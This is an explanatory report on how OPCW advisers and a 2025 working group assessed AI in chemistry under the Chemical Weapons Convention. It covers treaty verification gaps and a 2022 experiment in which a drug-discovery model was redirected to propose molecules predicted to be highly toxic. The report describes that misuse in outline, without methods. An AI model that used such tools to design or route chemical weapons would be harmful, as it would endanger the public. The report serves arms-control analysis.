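# How chemical weapons experts have assessed artificial intelligence in chemistry

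## What does the chemical weapons ban cover, and what does AI do in chemistry?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements it. Chemists now use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose molecules, plan how to make them and run laboratories. The OPCW's scientific advisers have followed AI for more than a decade, and they and other chemical security experts have studied what these tools mean for the ban. An OPCW working group published the fullest assessment in March 2026.

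### A ban that turns on purpose

The treaty includes lists of chemicals, but its ban is much wider than those lists. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill people or animals, disable them temporarily or harm them permanently by acting on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it is made. Any such chemical is a chemical weapon unless the holder has it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

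The permitted purposes cover a broad range: industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement (including domestic riot control), and military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the treaty does not list forbidden purposes, so any purpose outside the permitted ones is banned. The types and quantities of chemicals must also fit the purpose, so a state cannot simply claim a permitted one. For example, a laboratory that tests protective masks could plausibly hold a few grams of a nerve agent, but not several tonnes. The ban also covers precursors (the ingredients used to make toxic chemicals), munitions designed to release toxic chemicals, and equipment designed specifically for use with those munitions.

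Under this rule, chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when somebody releases it to hurt people, even though waterworks use it every day and it appears on none of the treaty's lists. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that the rule was drafted this way because the treaty had to cover toxic chemicals that nobody had yet developed, as well as the known ones.

### The Schedules, and what states must report

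The lists, called Schedules, have the narrower purpose of identifying the chemicals that states must report and inspectors may check. Sarin, a nerve agent with practically no civilian use, is in Schedule 1. Phosgene, a gas that armies used in the First World War and factories now use to make plastics, is in Schedule 3. The table below lists the criteria from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Chemicals* alongside the inspection rules from the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for British firms.

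| Group | What belongs in it | Which sites face routine inspection | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Past chemical weapons and other high-risk chemicals, with little or no peaceful use | Any declared production facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities | Those handling more than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
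| Schedule 3 | Past weapons and other risky chemicals that industry may make in large quantities | Those making more than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Ordinary products of plants that could also make toxic chemicals | Those making more than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Some entries in the Schedules cover whole families of related molecules, so the lists include many chemicals. States declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals between 1997 and the end of 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC). The lists change slowly. States first amended them in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022).

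A declaration is a state's regular report to the OPCW on its relevant chemicals, facilities and trade. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), requires each state to report the national totals of each Schedule 2 chemical produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the previous year, with the trade figures broken down by partner country. If one state reports an export and its partner reports no matching import, the OPCW has reason to ask about the discrepancy.

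Suppose a chemist discovers a very poisonous compound, X, that is on no Schedule. A university can lawfully keep five grams of it to study how the body breaks it down, because research is a permitted purpose and the amount is consistent with it. If an army then orders drums of X to fill shells, the army's X is a chemical weapon, starting with the first gram made for that use. The yearly industrial declaration has no line for X in either case. A government that admitted to holding X as a weapon would have to declare and destroy it, but a government breaking the treaty in secret is unlikely to admit it.

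The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX* makes a partial exception by requiring a list of sites that make more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in a year. The threshold falls to 30 tonnes for a plant making a single such chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. But each entry gives only the site's name, address, main activities and a broad band of output, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, without naming the chemicals. When inspectors visit, their particular task is to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, and X is not a Schedule 1 chemical. Routine checking therefore mostly does not cover X, even though the Convention prohibits its use as a weapon. The drafters accepted that gap because no state could report on every toxic substance in its economy.

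### Routine and challenge inspections

Routine inspections compare declarations with what is on site. According to the UK government, the company briefs a team of two to four inspectors, who tour the site if they need to, inspect the plant and review the records. They check whether the declared figures are accurate, whether anyone is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and whether scheduled chemicals are being diverted.

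Inspectors can visit only a fraction of the lower-risk sites each year. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits a state's annual inspections of Schedule 3 and unscheduled production sites, combined, to three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites of these kinds, up to a maximum of 20. A state with 100 such sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections a year, and a state with 1,000 can receive at most 20.

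The treaty has a stronger instrument for suspicions about undeclared sites, the challenge inspection. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand an inspection of any location in any other member state, with 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the border. The inspected state may shield sensitive matters unrelated to the treaty, but it has no right to refuse the inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members, 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

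In principle, then, inspectors could look for compound X anywhere, but no state had asked for a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States preferred missions that the OPCW arranged case by case, in Syria and in countries such as Germany, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Inspectors still train for challenge inspections, though 51 of the 193 members had not yet told the OPCW at which airport or border post a team should arrive.

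### Who advises and who decides

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* sets out the division of labour. The Secretariat is the OPCW's permanent staff, including the inspectors, and is led by a Director-General. It collects declarations, carries out inspections and reports to the Executive Council any doubts about compliance that it cannot resolve with the state concerned. Its staff may not take instructions from any government.

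Member states make decisions through the Conference of the States Parties and the Executive Council. The Conference, in which every state has one vote, is the higher body. It normally meets once a year, approves the budget and appoints the Director-General. It tries to act by consensus, but if it can't reach one after a further 24 hours of effort, it can decide by two thirds of those voting. The Executive Council has 41 members, who serve two-year terms. It supervises the Secretariat, handles suspected breaches and can take a grave and urgent case to the United Nations Security Council. For most matters of substance, it needs the votes of two thirds of all its members.

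The Scientific Advisory Board has no such powers and only advises on developments in science and technology that could affect the treaty. Its members, 25 of them in 2024, are independent experts who speak for themselves rather than for their governments. The Director-General appoints them after consulting states. When a subject needs more specialised attention, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group to study it and make recommendations, as happened with AI. The AI group's recommendations are not binding. The Secretariat can act on some of them within its existing powers and budget, and the rest need the agreement of states.

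For most of the OPCW's history, its largest job was to watch states destroy the chemical weapons they had declared. That job ended on 7 July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last declared munition at a plant in Kentucky and the OPCW (2023) confirmed that no declared stockpile remained. In total, states destroyed 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, according to an OPCW figure cited in *The Chemical Disarmament and the United States* (Nayan, 2023).

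Chemical weapons may still exist outside the declared stocks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* noted that Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the treaty, and members can hide weapons. In August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria that the former Assad government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). With the declared stocks gone, the OPCW turned to keeping chemical weapons from re-emerging. The Director-General said in July 2023 that the use and threatened use of toxic chemicals would remain a priority (OPCW, 2023). New ways of doing chemistry matter more to this work than to counting existing weapons.

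### From an idea to a flask

These AI tools are mostly programs that learn patterns from data. *Atoms and Algorithms*, a set of OPCW teaching slides by Clapham, Hotchkiss and Povoden, describes the usual procedure. Developers collect examples and divide them into three sets. They use the training data to fit the model, the validation data to tune it, and the testing data, which is new to the model, to judge the result. Even a sophisticated program will produce a bad model if the examples are bad.

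A chemist who wants a painkiller that is gentler on the stomach than aspirin has far too many possible molecules to check one by one. Clapham and colleagues put the number of possible small organic molecules at about 10<sup>60</sup>, a one followed by sixty zeros. A computer that had checked a billion of them every second since the beginning of the universe would have checked fewer than 10<sup>27</sup>, a negligible fraction. Molecular design is the use of AI to propose new molecules with chosen properties, so the chemist does not have to search blindly. A model learns from known medicines how atoms tend to fit together, then generates structures that resemble those medicines in some respects and differ in others.

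Most of these proposals will be useless, so chemists also use AI for property prediction, which means estimating a molecule's properties, such as toxicity, from its structure. The model learns patterns from laboratory measurements of existing molecules and applies them to molecules that nobody has made. For the painkiller, the chemist would want to know whether a candidate dissolves in water, keeps on a shelf and is likely to damage the liver. The two tools often work in a loop, with the estimates guiding the next round of proposals. If the process narrowed ten thousand candidates to forty, those forty would still exist only as designs with estimated properties, and the estimates are usually least reliable for the molecules that differ most from anything in the training data.

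Next the chemist has to find a way to make one. Retrosynthesis means working backwards from the target molecule to simpler starting materials and the steps that join them. Clapham and colleagues use aspirin as an example. Aspirin is salicylic acid with a small group of atoms attached, so the sensible place to cut is the bond between the two, and salicylic acid is easy to buy. A new painkiller may need six or seven such cuts, with several choices at each, so the number of possible routes multiplies quickly. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the working group explains that AI tools learn reaction rules from records of past experiments and chain them into complete routes. Other programs work forwards, predicting what will form from given ingredients and conditions, so the chemist can check a route before spending money on it.

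So far, all the work has been done on a computer. The chemist could now go to the bench or use a cloud laboratory, an automated facility that runs experiments customers submit over the internet. The customer writes digital instructions, the provider's robots carry them out, and the measurements come back as data. The chemist never touches the materials and may live on another continent, but still decides what to try. If the first attempt yields very little painkiller, the chemist reads the results and orders another run at a different temperature.

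In a self-driving laboratory, AI also chooses the next experiment. The chemist sets a goal, such as the highest yield with the least waste. The system runs a few trials, feeds the results into a model, picks the conditions that look most informative or most promising, and repeats the cycle, overnight if necessary. The OPCW report distinguishes self-driving laboratories, which change how experimental choices are made, from cloud laboratories, which change who can use a laboratory. A single facility can do both, since some self-driving laboratories take remote users. The chemist ends up with a small amount of a real substance and measurements in place of predictions. If the substance is meant as a medicine, it still needs years of safety tests and clinical trials before it can reach a pharmacy.

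### Tacit knowledge, uplift and dual use

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not carry. According to the OPCW report, chemists build it up through troubleshooting, optimisation and scale-up (moving from a small flask to a large vessel). For example, a written procedure for the painkiller might say to heat the mixture gently until it clears. If it does not clear, an experienced chemist knows what to do but may not be able to explain how they know.

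Uplift is the extra ability that a tool gives a person, compared with what they could do without it. Suppose a student plans a route to the painkiller in an hour with a retrosynthesis program, and would have needed a week with textbooks and a search engine. The uplift is the time saved, not the route itself, because the student would have found the route anyway. A professional who could have planned the same route almost as quickly without the program gets very little uplift from it. A claim about uplift therefore means little unless it is clear who is using the tool, for which task, and what other resources they have.

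Something is dual-use if people can use it for both peaceful and harmful ends. The OPCW applies the term to chemicals and equipment, and AI experts extend it to software and knowledge. A toxicity estimate can help a drug company avoid poisons, but it could also help someone find one. The general purpose criterion was written for dual-use chemicals, so it depends on why someone holds a substance.

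## How did the treaty's scientific advisers come to study AI, and how did they work?

The Convention's member states hold a Review Conference about every five years to examine how the treaty is working. For each conference, the Scientific Advisory Board writes a report on the science that bears on the ban. AI was a side issue in the early reports but had become prominent by 2023. In 2024, the OPCW's Director-General decided AI needed its own working group.

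### Early advice, 2012 to 2022

The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012) noted that scientists were sharing more data worldwide and that databases of chemicals were growing, particularly for chemicals that act on living things. The remark was about data, but chemical AI models learn from such collections. In 2017 the Board held a workshop in Brazil on new technologies for chemical security, where participants discussed uses of AI. The next report, the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018), had a section on big data, informatics and AI. The Board recommended that it and the Secretariat keep assessing these fields.

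The Board followed its own advice in June 2022 with a two-day workshop in The Hague, funded by the European Union. According to the OPCW working group's later account, the Board's members looked at drug discovery, automation and the planning of chemical syntheses, and weighed the risks against the opportunities. Three months earlier, Fabio Urbina and colleagues had published an experiment in which a drug-discovery model generated thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic. The Board therefore had a demonstration of possible misuse when it began its next report.

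### The 2023 report and the Director-General's response

The Board gave its first detailed advice on AI in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023), which it wrote for the Fifth Review Conference. The main analysis of AI takes up about three of the report's more than sixty pages. The report also covers subjects such as 3D printing, treatments for nerve agent poisoning and munitions dumped at sea. For the report as a whole, the Board drew on 21 meetings and workshops, with 546 participants from 50 states and 227 presentations. The Board removed the scientific references from the published version and offered a fully referenced one to member states on request, so outside readers cannot easily trace its statements to their sources.

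The Board called AI "a highly disruptive cross-cutting technology". It attributed the recent growth of AI in chemistry to larger libraries of small molecules, algorithms that could use them, and more computing power. Machine learning was quickly displacing the toxicity prediction methods that had been state of the art in 2016, when the Board reported on a workshop on the subject, although regulators did not yet recognize the new models as fully as older, better-tested ones. In early 2022, the first drug that AI had both discovered and designed entered clinical trials, after less than 30 months of work.

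Retrosynthesis, which means planning a synthesis backwards from the target molecule, had also advanced quickly. Chemists sometimes reach a target by first making a molecule more complicated, a step that is hard to think of when working backwards. Programs had catalogued about 500 of these sequences until a new algorithm raised the number to more than 46,000. But the Board noted that organic chemistry still had little usable data, and that a model's success in predicting syntheses depended directly on the amount and quality of its data.

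Based on this evidence, the Board recommended that the Secretariat consider how easily and quickly people might use AI to discover new toxic compounds and new routes to toxic compounds, and whether robots could automate both the design and the production. It also recommended that the OPCW consider using AI to strengthen verification, find less toxic substitutes for industrial chemicals and speed up the search for medical treatments. The Board did not estimate how large the risk was or how much easier or faster any of the harmful work had become.

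The Director-General, Fernando Arias, replied in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023), dated the same day, 22 February. He called the spread of AI "particularly striking" and described its benefits before its dangers. He shared the Board's concern about new toxic chemicals and new ways to make existing ones. He did not repeat its concern about automated production, and in his remarks on AI he mentioned robotics only as a way to make operators safer. He agreed that the Board should watch how AI and changes in the drug industry might affect chemicals that act on the central nervous system, some of which the Board considered as lethal as nerve agents.

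Arias then asked the Board to follow AI "with renewed interest", explore what it could do and identify specific opportunities for the Secretariat. The last part of that request helps explain why much of the work that followed was about how the OPCW could use AI itself.

The Review Conference met from 15 to 19 May 2023 and ended without consensus, so member states gave no agreed response to the Board's advice on AI. The work continued because the Director-General can convene experts and set up temporary working groups without a vote. Without an agreed response from member states, it was up to him and the Secretariat to take the work forward.

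### Three meetings in 2024

On 22 and 23 April 2024 Arias brought ten experts to The Hague to discuss what AI could do in chemistry and where it was heading. The OPCW describes them as external, though two were members of the Scientific Advisory Board. AiXist (2025), a consortium of non-governmental organisations concerned with existential risks from AI, lists IBM, Google DeepMind, Accenture and academic institutions among the participants. All three companies also employed members of the later working group or people who spoke to it.

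The Secretariat's language became more urgent after the meeting. In a note that June, the OPCW (2024) stressed "the need for immediate action" to explore AI's capabilities in greater depth. On 28 June Arias gave the keynote address at the German foreign ministry's conference in Berlin on AI and weapons of mass destruction. *Morocco to host talks on 'worrying' prospect of AI chemical weapons* (Stickings, 2024) reported that he described AI as a "high risk" at a time of global tensions. In the OPCW working group's milder summary of the same speech, Arias called for continuous discussion so that AI would strengthen arms control and not undermine it. Both accounts can be accurate.

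The Board also treated AI as part of its job. According to the OPCW (2024) record of the Board's 2024 session, Günter Povoden, an Austrian army officer, named AI first among the emerging technologies that the Board had to assess. In July Arias told the Executive Council that he would set up a temporary working group, which Povoden later joined. The OPCW says Arias did this because AI was developing at an unprecedented pace and needed continued monitoring.

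The largest of the year's meetings therefore took place after the decision. From 22 to 24 October 2024, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat on how AI could help to implement the Convention. A joint press release by the OPCW (2024) and Morocco's national authority for the treaty reported 200 attendees, while the working group later reported 190. Both reported that 46 member states took part, just under a quarter of the total. These states came from all five of the OPCW's regional groups.

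Its programme, published by the OPCW (2024), was broad and included a session on AI in the peaceful uses of chemistry. It listed, among others, the chief digital officer of the chemical company Evonik, the head of a United Nations centre on AI and robotics, and a manager from the Malaysian petrochemical firm PETRONAS Chemicals. A meeting this large and mixed was better suited to comparing countries' experience than to examining technical claims closely. According to the OPCW, the Secretariat learned from the year's events that some member states had advanced AI and good data systems, while others lacked the expertise, the money or the rules to protect sensitive data.

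### The working group's brief

The Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence had one year, from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Its terms of reference, which the OPCW reproduces in the final report, asked it to establish how AI affects the purpose of the Convention and to identify risks and opportunities. They listed six technical areas. For each area the group had to describe the state of the art and the progress it expected in the near term, and then answer three questions:

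- What can people do now that they could not do before?
- What limits progress, and which obstacles are likely to remain difficult or impossible to overcome?
- Which non-technical factors could speed up or slow down adoption?

Six more questions were about the treaty itself. They covered warning signs of misuse, AI applications mature enough for the OPCW to use, coming changes in the chemical industry, effects on verification, existing safeguards, and ways to promote responsible use. The group also had to recommend short-term and long-term actions.

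To cover all this, the members divided into four subgroups according to their expertise.

| Subgroup | Technical areas in its brief | What it mainly examined |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis and automation | Synthesis and retrosynthesis prediction; automated and remote production | Planning software, cloud laboratories, self-driving laboratories and their misuse |
| Data curation, protection and reliability | The same | AI for processing declarations, a chatbot for staff, data security and help for member states |
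| Data prediction and fusion | Prediction of properties and spectra; combining data from several sensors | Estimating toxicity and other properties, identifying unknown samples, and misuse of these tools |
| Simulation and training | The same | Virtual reality and other training tools for inspectors |

Only the first and third subgroups spent much of their effort on whether AI could help somebody make a chemical weapon. The second and fourth mainly studied how the OPCW and its members could use AI well. This division followed from the brief and is reasonable for an organisation that has thousands of declarations to process and inspectors to train. As a result, the risk assessment was only part of one year's work by 15 people, most of whom had other jobs.

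### Who sat on it

The chair was Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, who worked for the consulting firm Accenture in Germany. The vice-chair was Hajar Mousannif, a professor at Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco. Three of the 15 members, including the chair, were serving on the Board at the time. The OPCW says the members came from 14 member states. Their employers were in 12 countries, so the OPCW may have counted by nationality.

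Eight members worked at universities. Two came from military institutions, the Korea Military Academy and the Austrian armed forces' centre for defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and one at CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that maintains chemical databases. The other three worked for companies: Müller-Buschbaum at Accenture, Michael Kuiper at Google DeepMind, and Arthur Li at Chemical.AI, which makes software for planning syntheses.

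The company members brought knowledge that would have been hard to get elsewhere. People who work on synthesis-planning software are likely to know which data it is trained on, where its routes tend to fail and what a vendor could realistically check before giving a customer access. CAS works with the kind of reaction records that the Board had said in 2023 were scarce enough to limit prediction.

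These employers also had an interest in the group's conclusions. The group considered whether vendors of synthesis software should verify their users and block dangerous requests, and Chemical.AI is one of those vendors. The group also advised the OPCW to build or buy several AI systems, work that consulting firms and technology companies sell. The published member list gives affiliations but no other information about members' interests.

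The report shows no sign that members protected their employers. The group recommended that the Secretariat keep a list of synthesis-software vendors and pay special attention to tools the public can use without verification, neither of which favours the industry. Its measures for vendors do rely on outreach and encouragement, but a group with no vendors among its members might have reached the same position, since the OPCW has no power to regulate software companies.

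Academic members can also have a stake. Keunhong Jeong, then at the Korea Military Academy, is an author of at least five of the papers the group cites on predicting properties and identifying unknown chemicals. Some of these papers are specifically about nerve agents. Few people work on that subject, so a group that wanted expertise could hardly avoid relying on a member's own research, but readers should look for independent confirmation of those results.

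### How it gathered its evidence

The group first met informally online in January, shortly after its mandate started, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025). It held its first official meeting in The Hague from 9 to 11 April. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025), the members next met in Shanghai from 24 to 26 June, at an AI centre that China runs for cooperation with the BRICS countries, a grouping of emerging economies. The third meeting was in The Hague in September. Between March and November, the members also met online every two weeks to keep up with new developments.

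They heard 26 presentations. Members gave ten, invited experts gave 13, and Secretariat staff gave three on the needs and constraints of the verification and inspection divisions. The OPCW names 14 invited speakers, so two of them may have shared a presentation. Six of the 14 came from companies, including IBM, the chip designer NVIDIA and molecule.one, a Polish firm that makes synthesis-planning software. Six came from universities, one from an Italian foundation and one from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's experience with AI became a model for much of the advice on processing declarations.

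Google DeepMind and Chemical.AI each supplied both a member and an invited speaker, and members gave ten of the presentations, so the evidence is less independent than a reader would assume from the figure of 26. The group identified large language models as a source of risk, but none of its members or invited speakers came from OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the leading developers of such models.

The rest of the evidence came from published work, and its quality varies. The group's work on automated laboratories and misuse relied largely on reviews in scientific journals and on studies by policy institutes such as RAND and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Its advice on managing data rests partly on weaker material. For example, the OPCW cites an article by Rachel Galvez for Precisely, a company that sells data software, as evidence that good data governance can cut the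 time needed to prepare data for AI by about 75 per cent. The Secretariat expected a separate project, the OPCW's AI Research Challenge, to produce evidence on how well AI predicts chemical properties and spectra, but it had not yet supplied results that the group could use.

The European Union and the United States paid for the group's activities, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. Because these governments compete in AI, their support probably made the result easier for a wide range of states to accept. It also shows that the group was not purely a creation of the Secretariat.

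The subgroups brought their findings to the full group, which adopted all of them by consensus. The findings carry some weight because university chemists, army officers and company employees from at least four continents could all support them. But consensus also hides disagreement. If three members thought AI had already made chemical terrorism much more likely and the others did not, readers would see only the wording that everyone could accept. The report includes no separate opinions or record of differing views, so readers cannot tell whether the members were close to agreement from the start.

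Representatives of the group met in December 2025 to draft the final report, and the OPCW published it in March 2026. The group used AI in this work, with human experts making the final decisions, and described its use in an annex. Members contributed at different times and through different channels, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, helped combine their contributions into draft text. Nano Banana, an AI image generator, produced first versions of illustrations, which people then redrew or restyled.

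The group judged that people and AI together had produced better work than either could have alone. It offered no comparison to support this, such as a section drafted both ways, so this is best read as the members' impression. Readers also cannot tell which passages the model first drafted. This matters because the report's conclusions often depend on the choice between "can", "could" and "may", and a language model can easily lose such distinctions when it merges several contributions. The safeguard was the members' review, which the annex describes in little detail.

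### What it left undone

The report describes no experiments by the group. The group could have measured uplift directly by giving chemists with different levels of training the same harmless planning task, with and without AI, and comparing the results. That would have taken time and money, and a test with real chemical weapons would have been dangerous. The group instead recommended that the OPCW carry out "targeted exercises to explore real-world use cases" of automated laboratories, which left some of the most useful evidence for others to collect.

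The group also did not estimate any probabilities. It concluded that planning tools can lower technical barriers and reduce the time needed to find a route, but it did not say by how much or for whom. In 2023, the Board had also warned about ease and speed without measuring either.

The group discussed people who design new poisons, people who look for new ways to make known ones, customers who misuse remote laboratories, attackers who try to deceive detection systems, and users who cause harm by mistake, but it did not say which of these was the most likely or would do the most damage. It also did not distinguish between how AI might help a government's weapons programme and how it might help a small terrorist group, even though small groups, unlike governments, often cannot hire chemists.

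These omissions matter less for some of the group's conclusions than for others. The Secretariat can decide whether software could help it read handwritten declarations without knowing the probability of an attack. But the size and ranking of the risks matter a great deal to a government considering whether to restrict synthesis software or spend more on controlling chemicals, and the report contains little information about them.

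The most important omission in the OPCW report is that it does not directly answer which obstacles to making chemical weapons are likely to remain despite AI, although the group's terms of reference explicitly included that question. The report identifies the need for tacit knowledge and the difficulty of getting precursors, specialised equipment and supplies as past obstacles, and it explains how AI might reduce the need for tacit knowledge. On self-driving laboratories, the group cited a review by Alexander Tobias and Adam Wahab, who listed cost, intellectual property, safety and security among the factors that make the laboratories' long-term course hard to predict.

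The group had chosen to concentrate on developments directly relevant to the OPCW and to avoid "speculative or long-term technological possibilities", which may be why it did not go further. But the question already has practical consequences. The Convention's existing checks on chemicals and trade keep most of their value if precursors and equipment remain hard to get, however good the software becomes. If remote laboratories let people avoid handling precursors or equipment themselves, those checks would miss more, and the OPCW would have to look for warning signs in places where it currently has no inspectors.

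## Could AI invent new chemical weapons?

Most discussion of this question goes back to a short paper that Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They reported that a program built to design medicines could also propose thousands of poisons. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, and experts still disagree about how relevant the result is to real weapons.

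### The 2022 experiment

The paper began with an invitation to a 2021 conference where scientists and arms control experts discussed how new research might affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, helps to organise the conference every two years. The organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to talk about how somebody could misuse drug-discovery AI.

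Urbina and Ekins, who worked at the company, wrote that they had never considered the question. They worked on computers, not with dangerous materials, and used toxicity predictions to keep harmful molecules out of new medicines. Their co-authors, Lentzos of King's College London and Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, worked on security.

For the talk, the company set its design program to look for molecules with high predicted toxicity instead of avoiding them as usual. The researchers also steered it towards molecules resembling a known nerve agent. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents that were not in the training data. Many others were new, and the program predicted that they would be more toxic than the known agents.

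The researchers did not examine whether a chemist could make the molecules, and they did not use retrosynthesis software to look for a way. They also withheld details of the method. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalled that Spiez Laboratory approved the paper before submission, and that the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more details.

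### What it showed and what it left open

The experiment's clearest result was how easy the change was. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, the researchers showed that a user can easily redirect a design tool and that the search then yields many candidates, but not that the candidates were toxic. The review attributes the dual-use problem to the redirection alone.

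Some specialists found this obvious. In *A different shade of grey*, a reply written a month after the paper, von Csefalvay (2022) said that practically anyone who had done this kind of drug design knew the goal could be reversed. That may be true, but people who had worked with toxicity models for decades said they had never thought about misuse, so the original paper was also evidence that the field had paid little attention to the problem.

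The known agents on the list are the best evidence that the program was not producing nonsense, because they are known to be deadly. But the researchers had steered the search towards one such agent, so it is less surprising that the program found it and some of its relatives. Those results are little evidence of how well the program would do with unfamiliar chemistry, and the toxicity of the thousands of new molecules remains unknown. The experiment also did not examine the many requirements besides toxicity that a weapon has to meet.

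The researchers themselves sometimes claimed more than their evidence supported. They wrote that a machine could feasibly create a deadly chemical weapon without human involvement, although their program had only produced designs. For the rest of the process, they pointed to other people's progress in automated synthesis.

Later accounts also made the finding sound stronger by leaving out qualifications. Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, introduced a podcast with two of the authors by saying the model could design thousands of new weapons at least as toxic as a well-known nerve agent, omitting the word "predicted". The working group kept that word in its 2026 summary of the experiment but did not mention that nobody had made or tested the molecules.

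Other early commentators were sceptical because AI had achieved little in medicine. An opinion piece in The Japan Times (2022) argued that computers were good at finding new uses for existing classes of drugs but had not proved good at inventing new ones, so they were unlikely to invent new weapons either. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* similarly argued that drug design involves many difficult steps, which partly explains why AI had produced no miracle cures and probably would not soon produce "apocalyptic poisons".

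This argument is weaker than it was in 2022. According to the OPCW report, several AI-designed drug candidates have now reached Phase II clinical trials, which test whether a drug works in patients. Programs can evidently propose new molecules worth testing at that stage. But companies still had to make and test compounds in the laboratory first, and even the fast projects that the working group described took two to three years to get through the early stages. The record in medicine suggests that AI can shorten the search for a molecule with a chosen effect, but that much of the laboratory work remains.

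### The authors and their critics

The paper brought its authors much official attention. Ekins lists a White House briefing the month the paper was published, a talk to the Australia Group (countries that coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological materials), an invitation to the OPCW's June 2022 workshop and a phone call with the FBI. Lentzos said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the research could be "a useful springboard for policy development".

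In July 2022, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published a follow-up letter, *A teachable moment for dual-use*. The next year they made ten recommendations. These included more ethics training for computing students and teaching company scientists to recognise possible misuse. To control access, developers could use waiting lists, let outsiders use a model only through an interface the developer controls, and keep a human involved in its work. They also wanted publications to disclose possible misuse and regulation to limit access to some tools and knowledge.

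In his later slides, Ekins is more doubtful about the experiment. He credits the paper with getting more people to engage with the problem, but asks whether the experiment should have happened at all. He now recommends that researchers weigh the benefits and risks before starting such work, and that somebody oversee purely computational research that others could misuse. He also worries that governments could use restrictions on AI as part of a wider attack on science.

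von Csefalvay had raised a similar worry in 2022. He thought the chance of an AI-designed agent ever posing more than a theoretical threat was "very, very low", and that the authors were proposing to regulate a problem they had not shown to exist. Most people who use these tools do so for good purposes, and rules would slow them down without stopping a determined adversary.

He is probably right that controlled access would not stop a government with its own chemists, since similar software was already freely available. But that doesn't justify rejecting all ten recommendations. Training costs little and is worthwhile even if the risk is small. Restricting access to models would hinder many legitimate researchers, so it needs better evidence that the models really help attackers.

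The conference's own organisers responded more moderately. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) called the experiment a wake-up call but asked readers to consider it in a wider context. Invernizzi was an author of both papers, so this caution came partly from the original team. Brackmann and colleagues also argued that returning to a technology after a few years gives a more realistic view of its risks. They gave the example of 3D printing, which some had feared people would use to get around export controls on weapons-making equipment. By 2022 the technology had not developed as feared. AI may not follow the same course, but the example is a good reason to recheck early warnings.

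### Why toxicity predictions fail on unfamiliar molecules

Toxicity models are trained on chemicals that people have already tested, so they are less reliable for molecules unlike any of those. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of sales of Paris flats will probably value another Paris flat well. It will also give a price for a farm in Normandy, but that price will be unreliable. Chemists call the range of molecules for which a model has enough relevant data its applicability domain.

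A model extrapolates when it makes predictions about molecules unlike those in its training data. A small change in structure can alter whether the body absorbs a chemical, how quickly the body breaks it down and whether it reaches the organ where it would do harm. The model cannot learn the effects of such a change if its training data contain no similar molecules.

"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" (2022) reported that the new molecules lay in a region entirely separate from the thousands of tested chemicals used to train the toxicity model. The paper presented this as a sign of how far the program had gone beyond its data, but it is also a reason to distrust the predictions. The paper also claimed that some of the molecules were more toxic than any known agent, and a model has the fewest examples to learn from at such extremes.

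Another problem is that every model mistakenly rates some harmless molecules as deadly. A program that searches for the highest scores will find these molecules as well as real poisons, so the top of its list will usually look more dangerous than it is. Drug designers have the same problem with promising medicines, which is one reason they test so many compounds that turn out not to work.

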